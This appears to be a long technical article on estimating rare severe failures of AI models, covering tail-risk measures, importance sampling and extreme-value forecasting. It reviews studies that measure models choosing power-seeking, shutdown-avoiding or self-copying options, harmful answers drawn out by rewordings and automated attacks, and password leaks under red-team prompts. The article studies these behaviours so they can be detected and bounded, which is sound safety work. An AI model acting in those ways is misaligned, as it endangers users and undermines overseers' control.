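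The guarantee also lapses if users change how they use a model after release. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, address this with a method that adjusts as answers come in. It relies on a formula that turns expected shortfall into a minimum over a threshold t:

ES = min over t of [ t + E(max(X − t, 0)) / (1 − β) ],

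where X is the loss. For model A and the worst 0.1% of tasks, the best t is 1, and the formula gives 1 + 0.0135 / 0.001 = 14.5, as before. Because the part inside the brackets is an ordinary average, a system can update it after each answer. Chen, Shen and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall of the losses that actually occur approaches the target over time, even if someone changes the inputs strategically, and they tested the method on reducing toxic answers from language models. Their guarantee concerns the long run, so it doesn't rule out a bad first week.

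### Whose weights?

Critics of severity-weighted scores object that severity levels have an order but no natural distances between them, so an evaluator who publishes a single number has decided for readers how much worse one level is than another.

Comparing alternative weights only partly justifies a choice among them. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* compared four sets of MQM weights by how stable the resulting rankings were, on a scale where 1 means an identical order. The suggested weights of 1, 5 and 10 scored 0.27, while the other three sets scored about 0.05, so the researchers kept the suggested weights. But 0.27 is still low, and a stable ranking doesn't show that the weights reflect how much harm an error does.

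In some comparisons, the weights can't change the order. B had at least as many failures as A at "minor or worse", "serious or worse" and "severe", so B's loss is at least as high under any weights that increase with severity. The weights affect only the size of the gap. Snell and colleagues prove a general version of this for every measure in their family. An evaluator can therefore check the exceedance rates first, because the weights decide the ranking only if each model is worse than the other at some level.

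Suppose a third model, C, has 30 minor failures, no serious ones and two severe ones. It fails about a third as often as A but has twice as many severe failures. If a serious failure counts as 10 minor ones, A and C have the same total loss when a severe failure counts as 105 minor ones. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, C is slightly better, and with 1, 10 and 1,000 it is much worse. Publishing results under several weightings would show that the ranking depends on the weights. Publishing the break-even weight is simpler, because each reader only has to decide whether a severe failure is more or less than 105 times as bad as a minor one. However, the difference between one severe failure and two could easily be chance, and no choice of weights can fix that.

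### Numbers that rest on a few failures

Quantiles depend much less on the weights, but they don't reflect losses beyond the chosen point. If each of B's ten severe failures had a loss of 10,000 instead of 100, its 99.8th-percentile loss would still be 10. A developer judged by that percentile would have no incentive to prevent the worst one in 500 outcomes. This is the main reason to prefer expected shortfall, which over the worst 0.1% of tasks would rise from 100 to 10,000.

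That sensitivity has a price. A's one severe failure contributes 100 of the 145 points in its expected shortfall. Had A succeeded on that task, the figure would have been 4.6 instead of 14.5. The 95% upper bound on A's severe failure rate is about 4.7 in 10,000, so even if the rest of its worst ten tasks were only serious failures, its expected shortfall could be as high as

(4.7 × 100 + 5.3 × 10) / 10 ≈ 53.

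If A's true figure were 53, it would still be far better than B's estimate of 100, but nearly four times the estimate for A.

Weighted averages have the same weakness when the weights are steep. The number of tests needed to estimate an average loss to within 20%, with 95% confidence, is roughly

n = 96 × (E[L²] / E[L]² − 1),

where L is the loss on one task. If A's true rates matched its results, its plain failure rate would need about 9,500 tests. A loss with weights of 1, 2 and 3 would need about 10,200, and one with weights of 1, 10 and 100 about 182,000. Mild weights cost almost nothing, but they also barely separate A from B. The more a score depends on severe failures, the closer its sample size comes to what an evaluator would need to count severe failures alone.

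Supporters can reply that the uncertainty exists whichever number is reported, and that a pooled failure rate looks precise only because severe failures barely affect it. They can base the score on a larger share of outcomes, such as the worst 1%, or publish it with an interval. An interval as wide as A's would at least show a buyer not to rely on the estimate of 14.5.

### When harm has no ceiling

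When each severity level has a fixed weight, no single failure can count for more than the top level's weight. Real harm may have no such limit. An agent that leaks data might expose one customer or a hundred million, and both leaks could get the top severity grade. If evaluators measured the damage itself, a few enormous failures could make up most of the total.

A standard model for such losses is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a failure's loss exceeds x is x^(−α), for x of at least 1. A smaller α makes extreme losses more common. If α is above 1, the average loss is α/(α − 1), and if it is 1 or less, the average is infinite. With α at 1.1, the true average is 11. In 10,000 failures, a loss above about 4,300 would occur once on average, yet losses that large account for about 43% of the true average. Most samples of that size would therefore give an average well below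 11, while an occasional one would give an average far above it.

Adding tests reduces the error only slowly. Halving the error of an average ordinarily takes four times as many observations, but it takes about eight times as many for a Pareto distribution with α at 1.5, and about 2,000 times as many with α at 1.1. Expected shortfall is also an average, so it has the same problem. Quantile risk control doesn't avoid the problem either, because no finite test can rule out a small share of losses beyond the largest one observed. Its upper bound on expected shortfall is therefore infinite unless the evaluator can state a maximum loss.

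Quantiles and exceedance rates remain finite and measurable however extreme the largest losses are. An evaluator can therefore cap the loss at a stated level, report the average of the capped losses, and separately report the share of failures above the cap. This gives two numbers instead of one, and the second does not show how far above the cap those failures went. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, can estimate this distance from the moderately bad failures, if the pattern among them continues beyond the worst failure seen in the test.

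## The case for testing where severe failures are likely

An ordinary test contains few severe failures, which limits every method of reporting them. An evaluator can find more with the same number of tests by choosing tasks the model is more likely to fail. The raw results then overstate the failure rate, but the evaluator can correct for this if they know how much the test over- or under-represents each kind of task. This is the idea behind importance sampling, whose supporters hope that thousands of tests can measure what would take hundreds of thousands with plain sampling.

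### How reweighting recovers the true rate

Suppose 1% of an agent's real tasks involve deleting files, and the agent fails severely on one in 100 of those and never on anything else. Its severe failure rate is then 1 in 10,000, so a random sample of 10,000 real tasks would contain about one severe failure. An evaluator could instead draw half of the 10,000 tests from the deletion tasks and half from the rest, then weight each test by its group's share of real use divided by that group's share of the tests.

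| Kind of task | Share of real use | Share of tests | Weight | Expected severe failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes files | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 50 |
| Everything else | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 0 |

Adding the weights of the failures and dividing by the number of tests gives 50 × 0.02 / 10,000, or 1 in 10,000, which is the true rate. Estimating it to within 20% takes about 19,000 tests, compared with 960,000 for plain sampling.

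The general version works on single tests instead of groups. Let x be one test, meaning a task together with the model's answer. Let t(x) be the probability of x in real use, and q(x) the probability that the evaluator's procedure produces it. Let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The true failure rate p is the sum of t(x)h(x) over every possible x, and the estimate from n tests is

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ h(xᵢ) × t(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

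Each test comes up with probability q(x), so the average value of one term is

Σ q(x) × [t(x)/q(x)] × h(x) = Σ t(x) × h(x) = p.

The q(x) cancels, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average whatever sampling procedure the evaluator chose. The choice does affect how far a single estimate tends to be from the truth. The variance is

(1/n) × [ Σ h(x) × t(x)²/q(x) − p² ].

If q equals t, this reduces to p(1 − p)/n, the ordinary variance of a failure rate. The sum is large when the evaluator rarely samples a failure that is common in real use, because t²/q is then large. It is smallest when the evaluator samples only failures, each in proportion to how often it occurs in real use. Every weight would then equal p, and a single test would give the exact rate. No one can sample this way without already knowing which tests fail, so practical methods try to approximate it.

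### Failures that the sampling misses

The estimate is unbiased only if q(x) is above zero for every failure that can occur in real use. Suppose the agent in the example also fails severely on one in 20,000 of its other tasks, which raises the true rate to about 1.5 in 10,000. An evaluator who tested only deletion tasks would estimate 1 in 10,000, which is a third too low, and running more deletion tasks would not correct the error.

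Splitting the tests evenly between the two groups makes the estimate right on average but still wrong in most runs. There is a 78% chance that the 5,000 tests on other tasks contain no failure. In that case the estimate is again about 1 in 10,000, and the usual 95% interval, about 0.7 to 1.3 in 10,000, excludes the true rate. If one of those tests does fail, its weight of 1.98 adds about 2 in 10,000 and roughly triples the estimate. An estimate to within 20% now takes about 430,000 tests, compared with 640,000 for plain sampling, so the saving has shrunk from a factor of 50 to 1.5.

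The evaluator's knowledge of the other tasks comes only from the 5,000 tests on them. With no failures in those tests, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6 in 10,000 on the failure rate, six times the estimate for deletion tasks. Importance sampling can therefore measure a known kind of failure very precisely, but it bounds the rate of unknown kinds no better than plain sampling would with the remaining tests.

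### Rates as low as one in a billion

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) sets out this problem for language models. The experiments used transformers (the standard design for language models) with one, two or four layers, far smaller than any commercial system. The "failure" was a harmless event in which the model's top choice for the next token was one particular token that it almost never chose. The inputs were random strings of tokens drawn from one of eight simple sources, such as hexadecimal characters, Python code or Spanish words.

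For each source and model, Wu and Hilton picked 256 target tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They found the rates by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to produce most of the target tokens even once.

Their two importance sampling methods drew inputs that made the target token more likely. Adjusting each position in the input separately worked better on the smaller models, while searching for combinations of tokens worked better on the larger ones.

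They compared these with activation extrapolation, which runs ordinary random inputs, records the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) and estimates how often they would reach the region that produces the target token. It never searches for an input that triggers the event. The better version split each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombined parts from different inputs, as if they were independent. This turned 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. A simpler version, which fitted a bell curve, was barely better than guessing the same rate for every token.

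Importance sampling did best, followed by the recombination method. But Wu and Hilton argue that importance sampling is at least as hard as finding a failure. They give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code designed so that no one can work out the input from it. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is infeasible, so importance sampling would estimate that hash's probability as zero. Someone who treated the hash as random could easily calculate the probability.

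### How the comparison had been scored

The ranking of these methods depends heavily on how an evaluator penalizes errors. Wu and Hilton used a score called the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true rate p and an estimate p̂, it is

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

The loss is about 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and about 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which the methods often gave. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates before scoring them, raising each estimate to a power, multiplying it by a constant and adding another constant. They chose the constants that gave the lowest loss on the other target tokens, whose true rates they knew.

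Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that this adjustment is impossible in practice because it requires the rates the method is supposed to estimate. They replaced the score with one that stays finite at zero and has a setting for how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They then repeated the comparison on the same models and inputs, without the adjustment, and added a new method of their own.

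The new method is based on splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a series of less rare ones. It starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes slightly altered copies of them and repeats. Multiplying together the shares kept at each step gives the probability of the whole event, so a one-in-a-billion event might take nine steps that each keep a tenth.

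Importance sampling often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest events, because it never found an input that triggered them. When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat every earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination beat splitting because it tends to overestimate. An evaluator who is mainly worried about missing a dangerous failure might reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate, but should choose the penalty before seeing which method scores best under it.

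All the methods were still very inaccurate. The standard deviation of their errors across target tokens ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten, or from a factor of 4 to more than 1,000. The reference rates are uncertain too. An event with a rate of one in a billion would occur only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a standard error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu consider this uncertainty too small to explain the methods' errors, though it matters for the rarest tokens. They also warn that splitting can reach activations that no real text would produce, and they describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not safety guarantees.

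### Harmful answers from safety-trained models

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to a more realistic failure, harmful answers from safety-trained models. They kept the requests the same but sampled answers from a version of the model that was more likely to give harmful ones. They weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the failure-prone one. A harmful answer that was a thousand times more likely from the failure-prone version counted as a thousandth of an answer.

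A version that fails more often doesn't always give better estimates. As its answers become less like the original's, the weights vary more, which can raise the variance of the estimates even though the sample contains more failures. Angell and colleagues tried a range of settings on 10% of the requests, chose the one that came closest to the ideal sampling procedure, and used it for every request.

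With 1,000 answers per request, their estimates mostly agreed with brute-force estimates from 10,000 answers. They also measured sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up) on small sets of leading questions, using two models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The reduction in samples was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer. Overall, they report matching brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and say that 500 samples are enough to estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000.

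The evidence for that last claim is weaker than the agreement suggests, because 10,000 answers are too few to measure a rate near 1 in 10,000. They would contain about one harmful answer, and the 95% interval for the rate would run from about 0.03 to 5.6 in 10,000. Even at a rate of 1 in 1,000, the 95% interval from brute-force sampling runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000.

The comparison also left out every request for which brute force found no harmful answers, so for Phi-4 it covered only about a quarter of the requests. Importance sampling would be most useful on the requests left out, but no one has checked its estimates for them. If those estimates are right, the savings could be far larger than 20 times.

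Low failure rates can still change how models compare. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B tied when each gave only its most predictable answer, but over 10,000 attempts per request, Qwen gave at least one harmful answer on 63.9% of requests and Llama on 74.0%.

### Learning which inputs fail

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) changed the tasks instead of the answers. They took nine grade-school maths problems that current models almost always solve and turned them into templates with blanks for names, objects and numbers. Each template had about 100,000 versions. A model answered each version several times, and failed if the majority answer was wrong or the vote was tied.

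The failures were concentrated on a few values. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came when one of the fractions was 2/7. In a problem about sugar and water, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures came when the recipe's ratio had a 1 for water. This value often led the model to convert cups into teaspoons needlessly.

Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, a standard way of learning where rare events happen. They began by sampling every value equally often. After each round, they calculated how common each value was among the failures, weighting each failure by t/q to correct for the sampling, and moved the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares. After ten rounds, they mixed in the original distribution at a share of between 10% and 50%. If the mixture contains a share λ of the original, q(x) is at least λ × t(x), so no weight can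 exceed 1/λ. With a 10% share, an unexpected failure has a weight of at most 10.

The table shows how many times fewer tests they needed than plain sampling to get an equally narrow interval, with a 10% share of the original distribution. The test count includes the tests they used to learn where the failures were.

| Model | Problem | Failure rate | Reduction in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Fruit harvest | 9.5 in 10,000 | 156 times |
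| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Fruit harvest | 31 in 10,000 | 17 times |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Fish lengths | 6.1 in 10,000 | 16 times |
| gpt-oss-20b | Fish lengths | 1.7 in 10,000 | 3.6 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Popcorn | 259 in 10,000 | none |

The 156-fold saving is an outlier. It comes from a problem on which Gemini repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong, so the method had an unusually narrow set of failures to find. All the other savings were 17-fold or less, and many were less than threefold. In the popcorn problem, failures were common and spread across many values, which left the method little to learn.

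Kim and colleagues say that savings grow as failures become rarer, but this doesn't hold for the rarest failures they measured. When the failure rate was below 5 in 10,000, the saving was about 2 to 9 times. A likely reason is that the method must find some failures by nearly plain sampling before it can learn from them, and at a rate of 1.7 in 10,000, finding the first one takes about 6,000 tests on average.

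A new test may also save somewhat less than this. The reported savings come from the best settings that Kim and colleagues tried, among those whose intervals contained the true rate about 99% of the time. To check this, they estimated the true rate from a billion resampled results, an estimate that an evaluator measuring an unknown rate wouldn't have.

"Five nines" in the title means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. The lowest rate Kim and colleagues measured was 1.7 in 10,000. For some models and problems they found no failures in a million draws, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 5.3 in a million at 99% confidence. But the draws reused stored answers to about 100,000 versions of each problem. If each version counted as one test, the bound would be ten times higher.

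The method showed differences that an ordinary benchmark would miss. On the fish problem, with 16 votes per question, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061% of the time. Most leaderboards would round both models' accuracy to 100%.

### Access to the model

Angell and colleagues' method requires the exact probability of each answer under both versions of the model, and building the failure-prone version requires the model's weights (its internal parameters). Developers have access to the probabilities and the weights, but most outside evaluators of commercial models have neither.

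Changing only the tasks avoids this. The probability of a test is the probability of the task multiplied by the probability of the model's answer to it. When the model stays the same, the answer's probability cancels from t/q, so the evaluator needs only the probabilities of the tasks. This let Kim and colleagues test Gemini, whose weights are not public. But changing the tasks doesn't help with failures that happen at random on any task, because no choice of tasks makes them more common.

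Longer tasks are harder because an agent's weight for a whole task is the product of its weights at each turn, so small differences build up. Suppose each turn's weight is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The average squared weight, which largely determines the variance, would be about 9 after 10 turns and about 70,000 after 50. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns, but they tested only single answers from models that don't reason before answering.

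Most of the evidence also comes from small models, and the savings might not carry over to the largest ones. Larger models could have more varied failures, making them harder to sample, or fewer and more concentrated failures, making them easier to sample.

### Grading the results

All four studies recorded only whether each test failed, but h(x) in the formula can be any loss. If the loss is weighted by severity, the formula estimates its average. One set of tests can also give an exceedance rate for every severity level. But a sampling procedure that produces many moderate failures may produce few severe ones, and the estimate for the top level would then depend on a few tests with large weights.

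Reweighting also doesn't correct the grader's mistakes, because the estimate converges on the rate of all flags, including false ones. In the file-deletion example, a grader that wrongly flagged 0.5% of tests would inflate the estimated severe rate as much as it would with plain sampling. A false alarm on an ordinary task has a weight of 1.98, so it adds as much to the estimate as 99 real failures on deletion tasks.

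But checking by hand takes much less work. To estimate the severe rate to within 20%, reviewers would read about 190 flagged tests instead of the 4,900 or so that plain sampling would produce. They could also search the deletion tasks for severe failures the grader missed. If the grader missed half of the severe failures, about one in 200 of the deletion tests it passed would be a severe failure. Reviewers would then need to read about 600 of those passed tests for a 95% chance of finding one, compared with 60,000 in a plain sample.

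### From a rate per prompt to a rate in real use

The studies all measured rates over artificial sets of inputs. Wu and Hilton used random tokens, Kim and colleagues gave every version of a maths problem the same probability, and Angell and colleagues estimated a separate rate for each request. A rate for one request is weak evidence of how the model responds to similar ones.

Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to get around the safety training. The rewordings often changed the estimated rate of harmful responses by several orders of magnitude. For one request about demeaning someone because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated rate was 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst rewording. If people used the original and the 25 rewordings equally often, the average rate would be at least 6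 in 100,000, more than ten million times the rate for the original.

Part of this can be checked without importance sampling. When Llama-3.1-8B answered 100 of the requests 100 times each with ordinary sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the worst rewordings.

To estimate a model's failure rate in real use, an evaluator has to sample requests in proportion to how often people make them, and also sample the model's answers. Angell and colleagues used their estimates to forecast the worst failure rate among unseen rewordings, but left estimating rates over a realistic population of prompts to future work.

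Starting with task categories may be more practical. In the file-deletion example, the estimate required only the share of real tasks that involved deleting files, not the probability of each prompt. A developer that keeps records of real use could count such tasks, test them more heavily and reweight the results, though it would have to guess in advance which categories were dangerous.

The failure rates in Kim and colleagues' study also differ from what users experience, because they are based on a majority vote over several answers, and someone who asks a question once gets only one. On the fish problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failure rate was 0.15% with 4 votes and 0.061% with 16, so the rate for a single answer is probably above 0.15%.

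### Searching for failures without a rate

Red teams and automated attacks also concentrate on inputs that are likely to cause failures, but the probability q(x) of trying each input is usually unknown, so the evaluator can't calculate a weight. A successful attack proves that the failure rate is above zero, but it doesn't show whether the failure would happen once in 1,000 uses or once in a trillion.

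Evaluators can convert some attacks into importance sampling. Wu and Hilton did this with an existing automated attack that changes a prompt one token at a time, and they argue that any search method would work if the evaluator could calculate the sampling ratios. An evaluator can calculate them for a program that chooses inputs with known probabilities, but not for a person who writes each attack after reading the model's last answer.

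For deliberate misuse, the effort an attacker needs to find a failure may matter more than how often it occurs in ordinary use. Almost no one would type a particular jailbreak by accident, but once someone publishes it, thousands of people can copy it. For accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, no one is searching for the failure, so the rate in ordinary use is what matters.

An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret than a successful one. If a red team tries 10,000 attacks and none succeeds, the rule of three doesn't give an upper bound on the failure rate in real use, because the attacks weren't a random sample of real tasks. The result is still evidence that failures are hard to find with the methods the team tried.

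## The case for extrapolating from small tests to large deployments

A model that would fail one time in 1,000 and one that would fail one time in a billion will both almost certainly pass a test that asks each question once, so the test can't distinguish them. Supporters of extrapolation want tests to measure how close each query came to causing a failure, because the queries that came closest may follow a pattern that an evaluator can extend to a far larger deployment. The evaluator can do this without first finding the dangerous tasks or having the model produce many severe failures during testing. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* points out that producing those failures could itself be dangerous.

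### The largest values in a sample

The method relies on extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Its main theorem is that if the distribution of a sample's largest value, after rescaling, settles into a stable shape as the sample grows, that shape belongs to one of three families. The Gumbel family includes quantities whose extremes become rare quickly, such as those with a normal or exponential distribution. The Fréchet family includes heavy-tailed quantities, such as Pareto losses. The Weibull family includes many quantities with a fixed maximum.

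An evaluator can estimate rare losses by fitting a curve to only the few largest losses in a test and extending it. The estimate can depend heavily on the type of curve. Suppose one task in 100 causes a loss of at least 10, and one in 1,000 a loss of at least 20. If the tail is exponential, each tenfold increase in rarity adds 10 to the loss, so one task in a million causes a loss of at least 50. If the tail is Pareto, each tenfold increase doubles the loss, so one task in a million causes a loss of at least 160. A test of 1,000 tasks contains too few large losses to determine reliably which curve is right.

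### Forecasting the riskiest query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied this idea to language models. They began with a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then converted each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

A probability of 0.001 becomes a score of −1.93, 0.5 becomes 0.37 and 0.99 becomes 4.60. The score has no upper limit, so a straight line on this scale cannot predict a probability above 100%.

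Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. If the highest scores belong to the Gumbel family, the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line near the top,

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fitted a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one query in n exceeds has an S of 1/n, so its forecast is

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a.

Suppose the ten highest of 1,000 test queries lie on a line, with elicitation probabilities from 0.01% for the tenth to 0.1% for the first. Then a is about −8.0 and b about −22.4. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by three-quarters, which gives these forecasts:

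| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1 million | 5.4% |

The same line forecasts how common risky queries are. For example, it predicts that about one query in 6.6 million would produce the behaviour at least 10% of the time. An evaluator can also combine the measured and forecast probabilities to estimate the chance of at least one failure when users ask each query once. That chance can be high even if no single query is very risky.

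Jones and colleagues expected the Gumbel family to fit partly because trying more queries resembles training a model for longer. The logarithm of a model's average error tends to fall linearly with the logarithm of the amount of training. The analogy is loose, so the case for the method depends mainly on how accurate its forecasts were.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The first experiments covered misuse. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, a model without safety training wrote 100,000 queries that tried to draw out harmful information. Jones and colleagues split these into small tests and larger "deployments", then compared the forecast from each test with what happened in its deployment. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, each with and without safety training.

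The second set of experiments covered misaligned actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 system prompts (instructions that set up an assistant for a particular job). The elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose the misaligned option.

The baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores, so its forecasts for the worst queries depended largely on typical ones. Most results give the average error in powers of ten, where 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of 10.

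| Forecast | Error of the tail method | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: probability for the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: share of system prompts that led to one | 1.05 | 4.1 |

For the riskiest system prompt, the average error in the probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When Jones and colleagues averaged the model's answers over ten questions, the advantage disappeared, with errors of about 0.07 and 0.06.

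Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports that 86% of misuse forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true risk. That figure is for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. Across all settings for the riskiest query, the share was 72%. Since the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. But many of these probabilities were tiny, and the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02. Larger tests reduced the average error from a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries to about 22 with 1,000.

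Most of the misuse experiments also defined the behaviour narrowly. They measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, which a developer can calculate without sampling any answers. A model that gave the same instructions in different words would have scored close to zero. Angell and colleagues hope their importance sampling can remove this limitation.

Jones and colleagues ran a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku by sampling 100 to 500 answers per query and counting those that contained the key word anywhere. Their forecasts for the riskiest query were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the test. When the riskiest query went from below 50% in the test to above 50% in deployment, they had predicted this three-quarters of the time. But these deployments had at most 10,000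 queries, and the top scores fell close to a straight line for many substances, though not all.

Sampling noise can also create a misleading tail. Suppose all 1,000 queries in a test have a true elicitation probability of 1%, and the evaluator samples 100 answers to each. By chance, the top ten queries would show rates of about 4% to 6%. The fitted line would then predict even higher rates in deployment, although the true probability is 1% for every query. Estimating each probability more precisely would reduce the problem, and Parulekar and Liu suggest that their splitting method could do this.

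### Errors that remain when the line is right

Jones and colleagues did not give uncertainty ranges for their forecasts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* later worked out where the errors come from. Some error would remain even if the highest scores followed a straight line exactly, because the top ten scores in any one test depend partly on chance.

This random error can be large. Suppose the line in the worked example is exactly right, so the true figure for 100,000 queries is 2.1%. The formulas in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* imply that about two-thirds of 1,000-query tests would give forecasts between roughly 1% and 15%. For a billion queries, where the true figure would be 29%, the range would be roughly 15% to 80%. A developer that wanted to keep the riskiest query below 5% could easily draw the wrong conclusion from one test.

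These forecasts also tend to be too high. The method assigns each test score a fixed rarity, which makes the fitted line rise too fast on average. In a test of 44 prompts and a deployment of 891, the average forecast on an exponential tail matches the expected result for a deployment about 2.7 times as large. The gap widens the further the forecast extrapolates. This fits the results of Jones and colleagues. Their forecasts for the riskiest misuse query were too low only 34% of the time, and in a related experiment their overestimates grew with distance. Assigning the rarities differently removes the bias but not the random error.

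### When the worst failures have a different cause

The tail may also not be straight. The forecast will be too low if risk rises faster than the line as queries get rarer, and too high if it rises more slowly. The second assumption is that the test includes the kinds of query that cause the worst failures in deployment.

Suppose the model fails half the time on a rare kind of query, such as requests in a language missing from its safety training, and one query in 20,000 is of this kind. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing none. The line from the worked example would still forecast a 2.1% failure rate for the worst of 100,000 queries, but about five of those queries would have a 50% failure rate. The near-failures in the test don't help predict these failures, which have a different cause. If a test of 1,000 queries contains none of a given kind, the evaluator can only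 use the rule of three to conclude that the kind probably makes up less than 0.3% of use.

Jones and colleagues' queries were probably less varied than real ones. In the main misuse experiments, one set of instructions generated all 100,000 queries about each substance. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* tested the forecast on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The risk score was based on the probability that a model's answer began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. It was about 60 times too low in one example with a small model, which the researchers chose to show a large error.

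This is the strongest evidence against relying on the method, since the errors underestimated the risk and appeared on real prompts. But it comes from one dataset and one mild behaviour, and the example used a test of only 250 prompts. Nobody has published a comparable check of severe failures in a large commercial deployment.

Extrapolation also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same source. Attackers who change their approach after seeing how a model responds would break that assumption.

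### Training a model to be easier to forecast

If common queries carry no information about rare ones, a better formula won't improve the forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* therefore changes the model. During training, the researchers repeatedly split a set of tasks at random into a small test set and a larger deployment set, forecast the worst scores in the deployment set from the test set, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error.

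A forecast can also become accurate because the model becomes as dangerous as predicted. In one early run, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a harmful response rose from about 11% to over 50%. The researchers then added a safeguard to block adjustments that would raise a task's risk score.

The main language-model experiment was a game in which the model had to keep a password secret. About one prompt in 300 was an especially strong attack, so a 44-prompt test usually contained none and an 891-prompt deployment usually contained at least one. Training for predictability cut the squared forecast error on held-out passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for ordinary safety training. Both methods greatly reduced the worst leaks.

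In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps, which appeared in only about one layout in 700. The forecast was for regret, meaning how far the agent's result fell short of the best possible one, rather than the probability of a failure. Training for predictability cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of 14, about as much as training the agent to do better did (15).

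A gentler version, designed to change the model as little as possible, cut the squared error on the toxic WildChat prompts by a factor of about 3, and the forecast improved on 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts. The researchers trained models of at most 8 billion parameters and tested them only on new examples of the kinds of task used in training. The results therefore don't show that training would make an unknown kind of failure predictable. Training against a risk score can also make the score less meaningful, because a model might leak the password later in its answer, which the score doesn't cover. The researchers checked 8,064 longer answers per model and found 388 leaks before training and none after.

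### How far to extend the line

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the test, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would require running a billion queries. They argue that going further takes only slightly more extrapolation, since the scale is logarithmic. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six powers of ten, twice as many as they checked. Random error grows with the distance extrapolated, and rarer kinds of query can appear with each extra power of ten.

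A developer could extrapolate over a smaller range by updating the forecast after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability seen so far and using the line to estimate how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. After a million real queries, a forecast for ten million would extend the line by one power of ten and would be based on real use. The developer would still need to estimate the probabilities for the riskiest of those queries, and this approach can't help when even one failure would be unacceptable.

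The forecasts can also be useful when they are only roughly right. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether to spend a fixed budget for automated attacks on many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. The forecast picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

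Evaluators can also use near-failures to guide further testing rather than to make a forecast. Eshra and colleagues apply splitting to whole prompts, raising the severity threshold at each step. They report estimating the probability of extremely long responses with as few as 200 evaluations, using only the model's answers. The evaluator observes the severe responses directly and doesn't have to assume that a trend continues. But the prompts are strings of word fragments that a formula selects, and Eshra and colleagues caution that these probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

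## The case that testing alone cannot rule out rare severe failures

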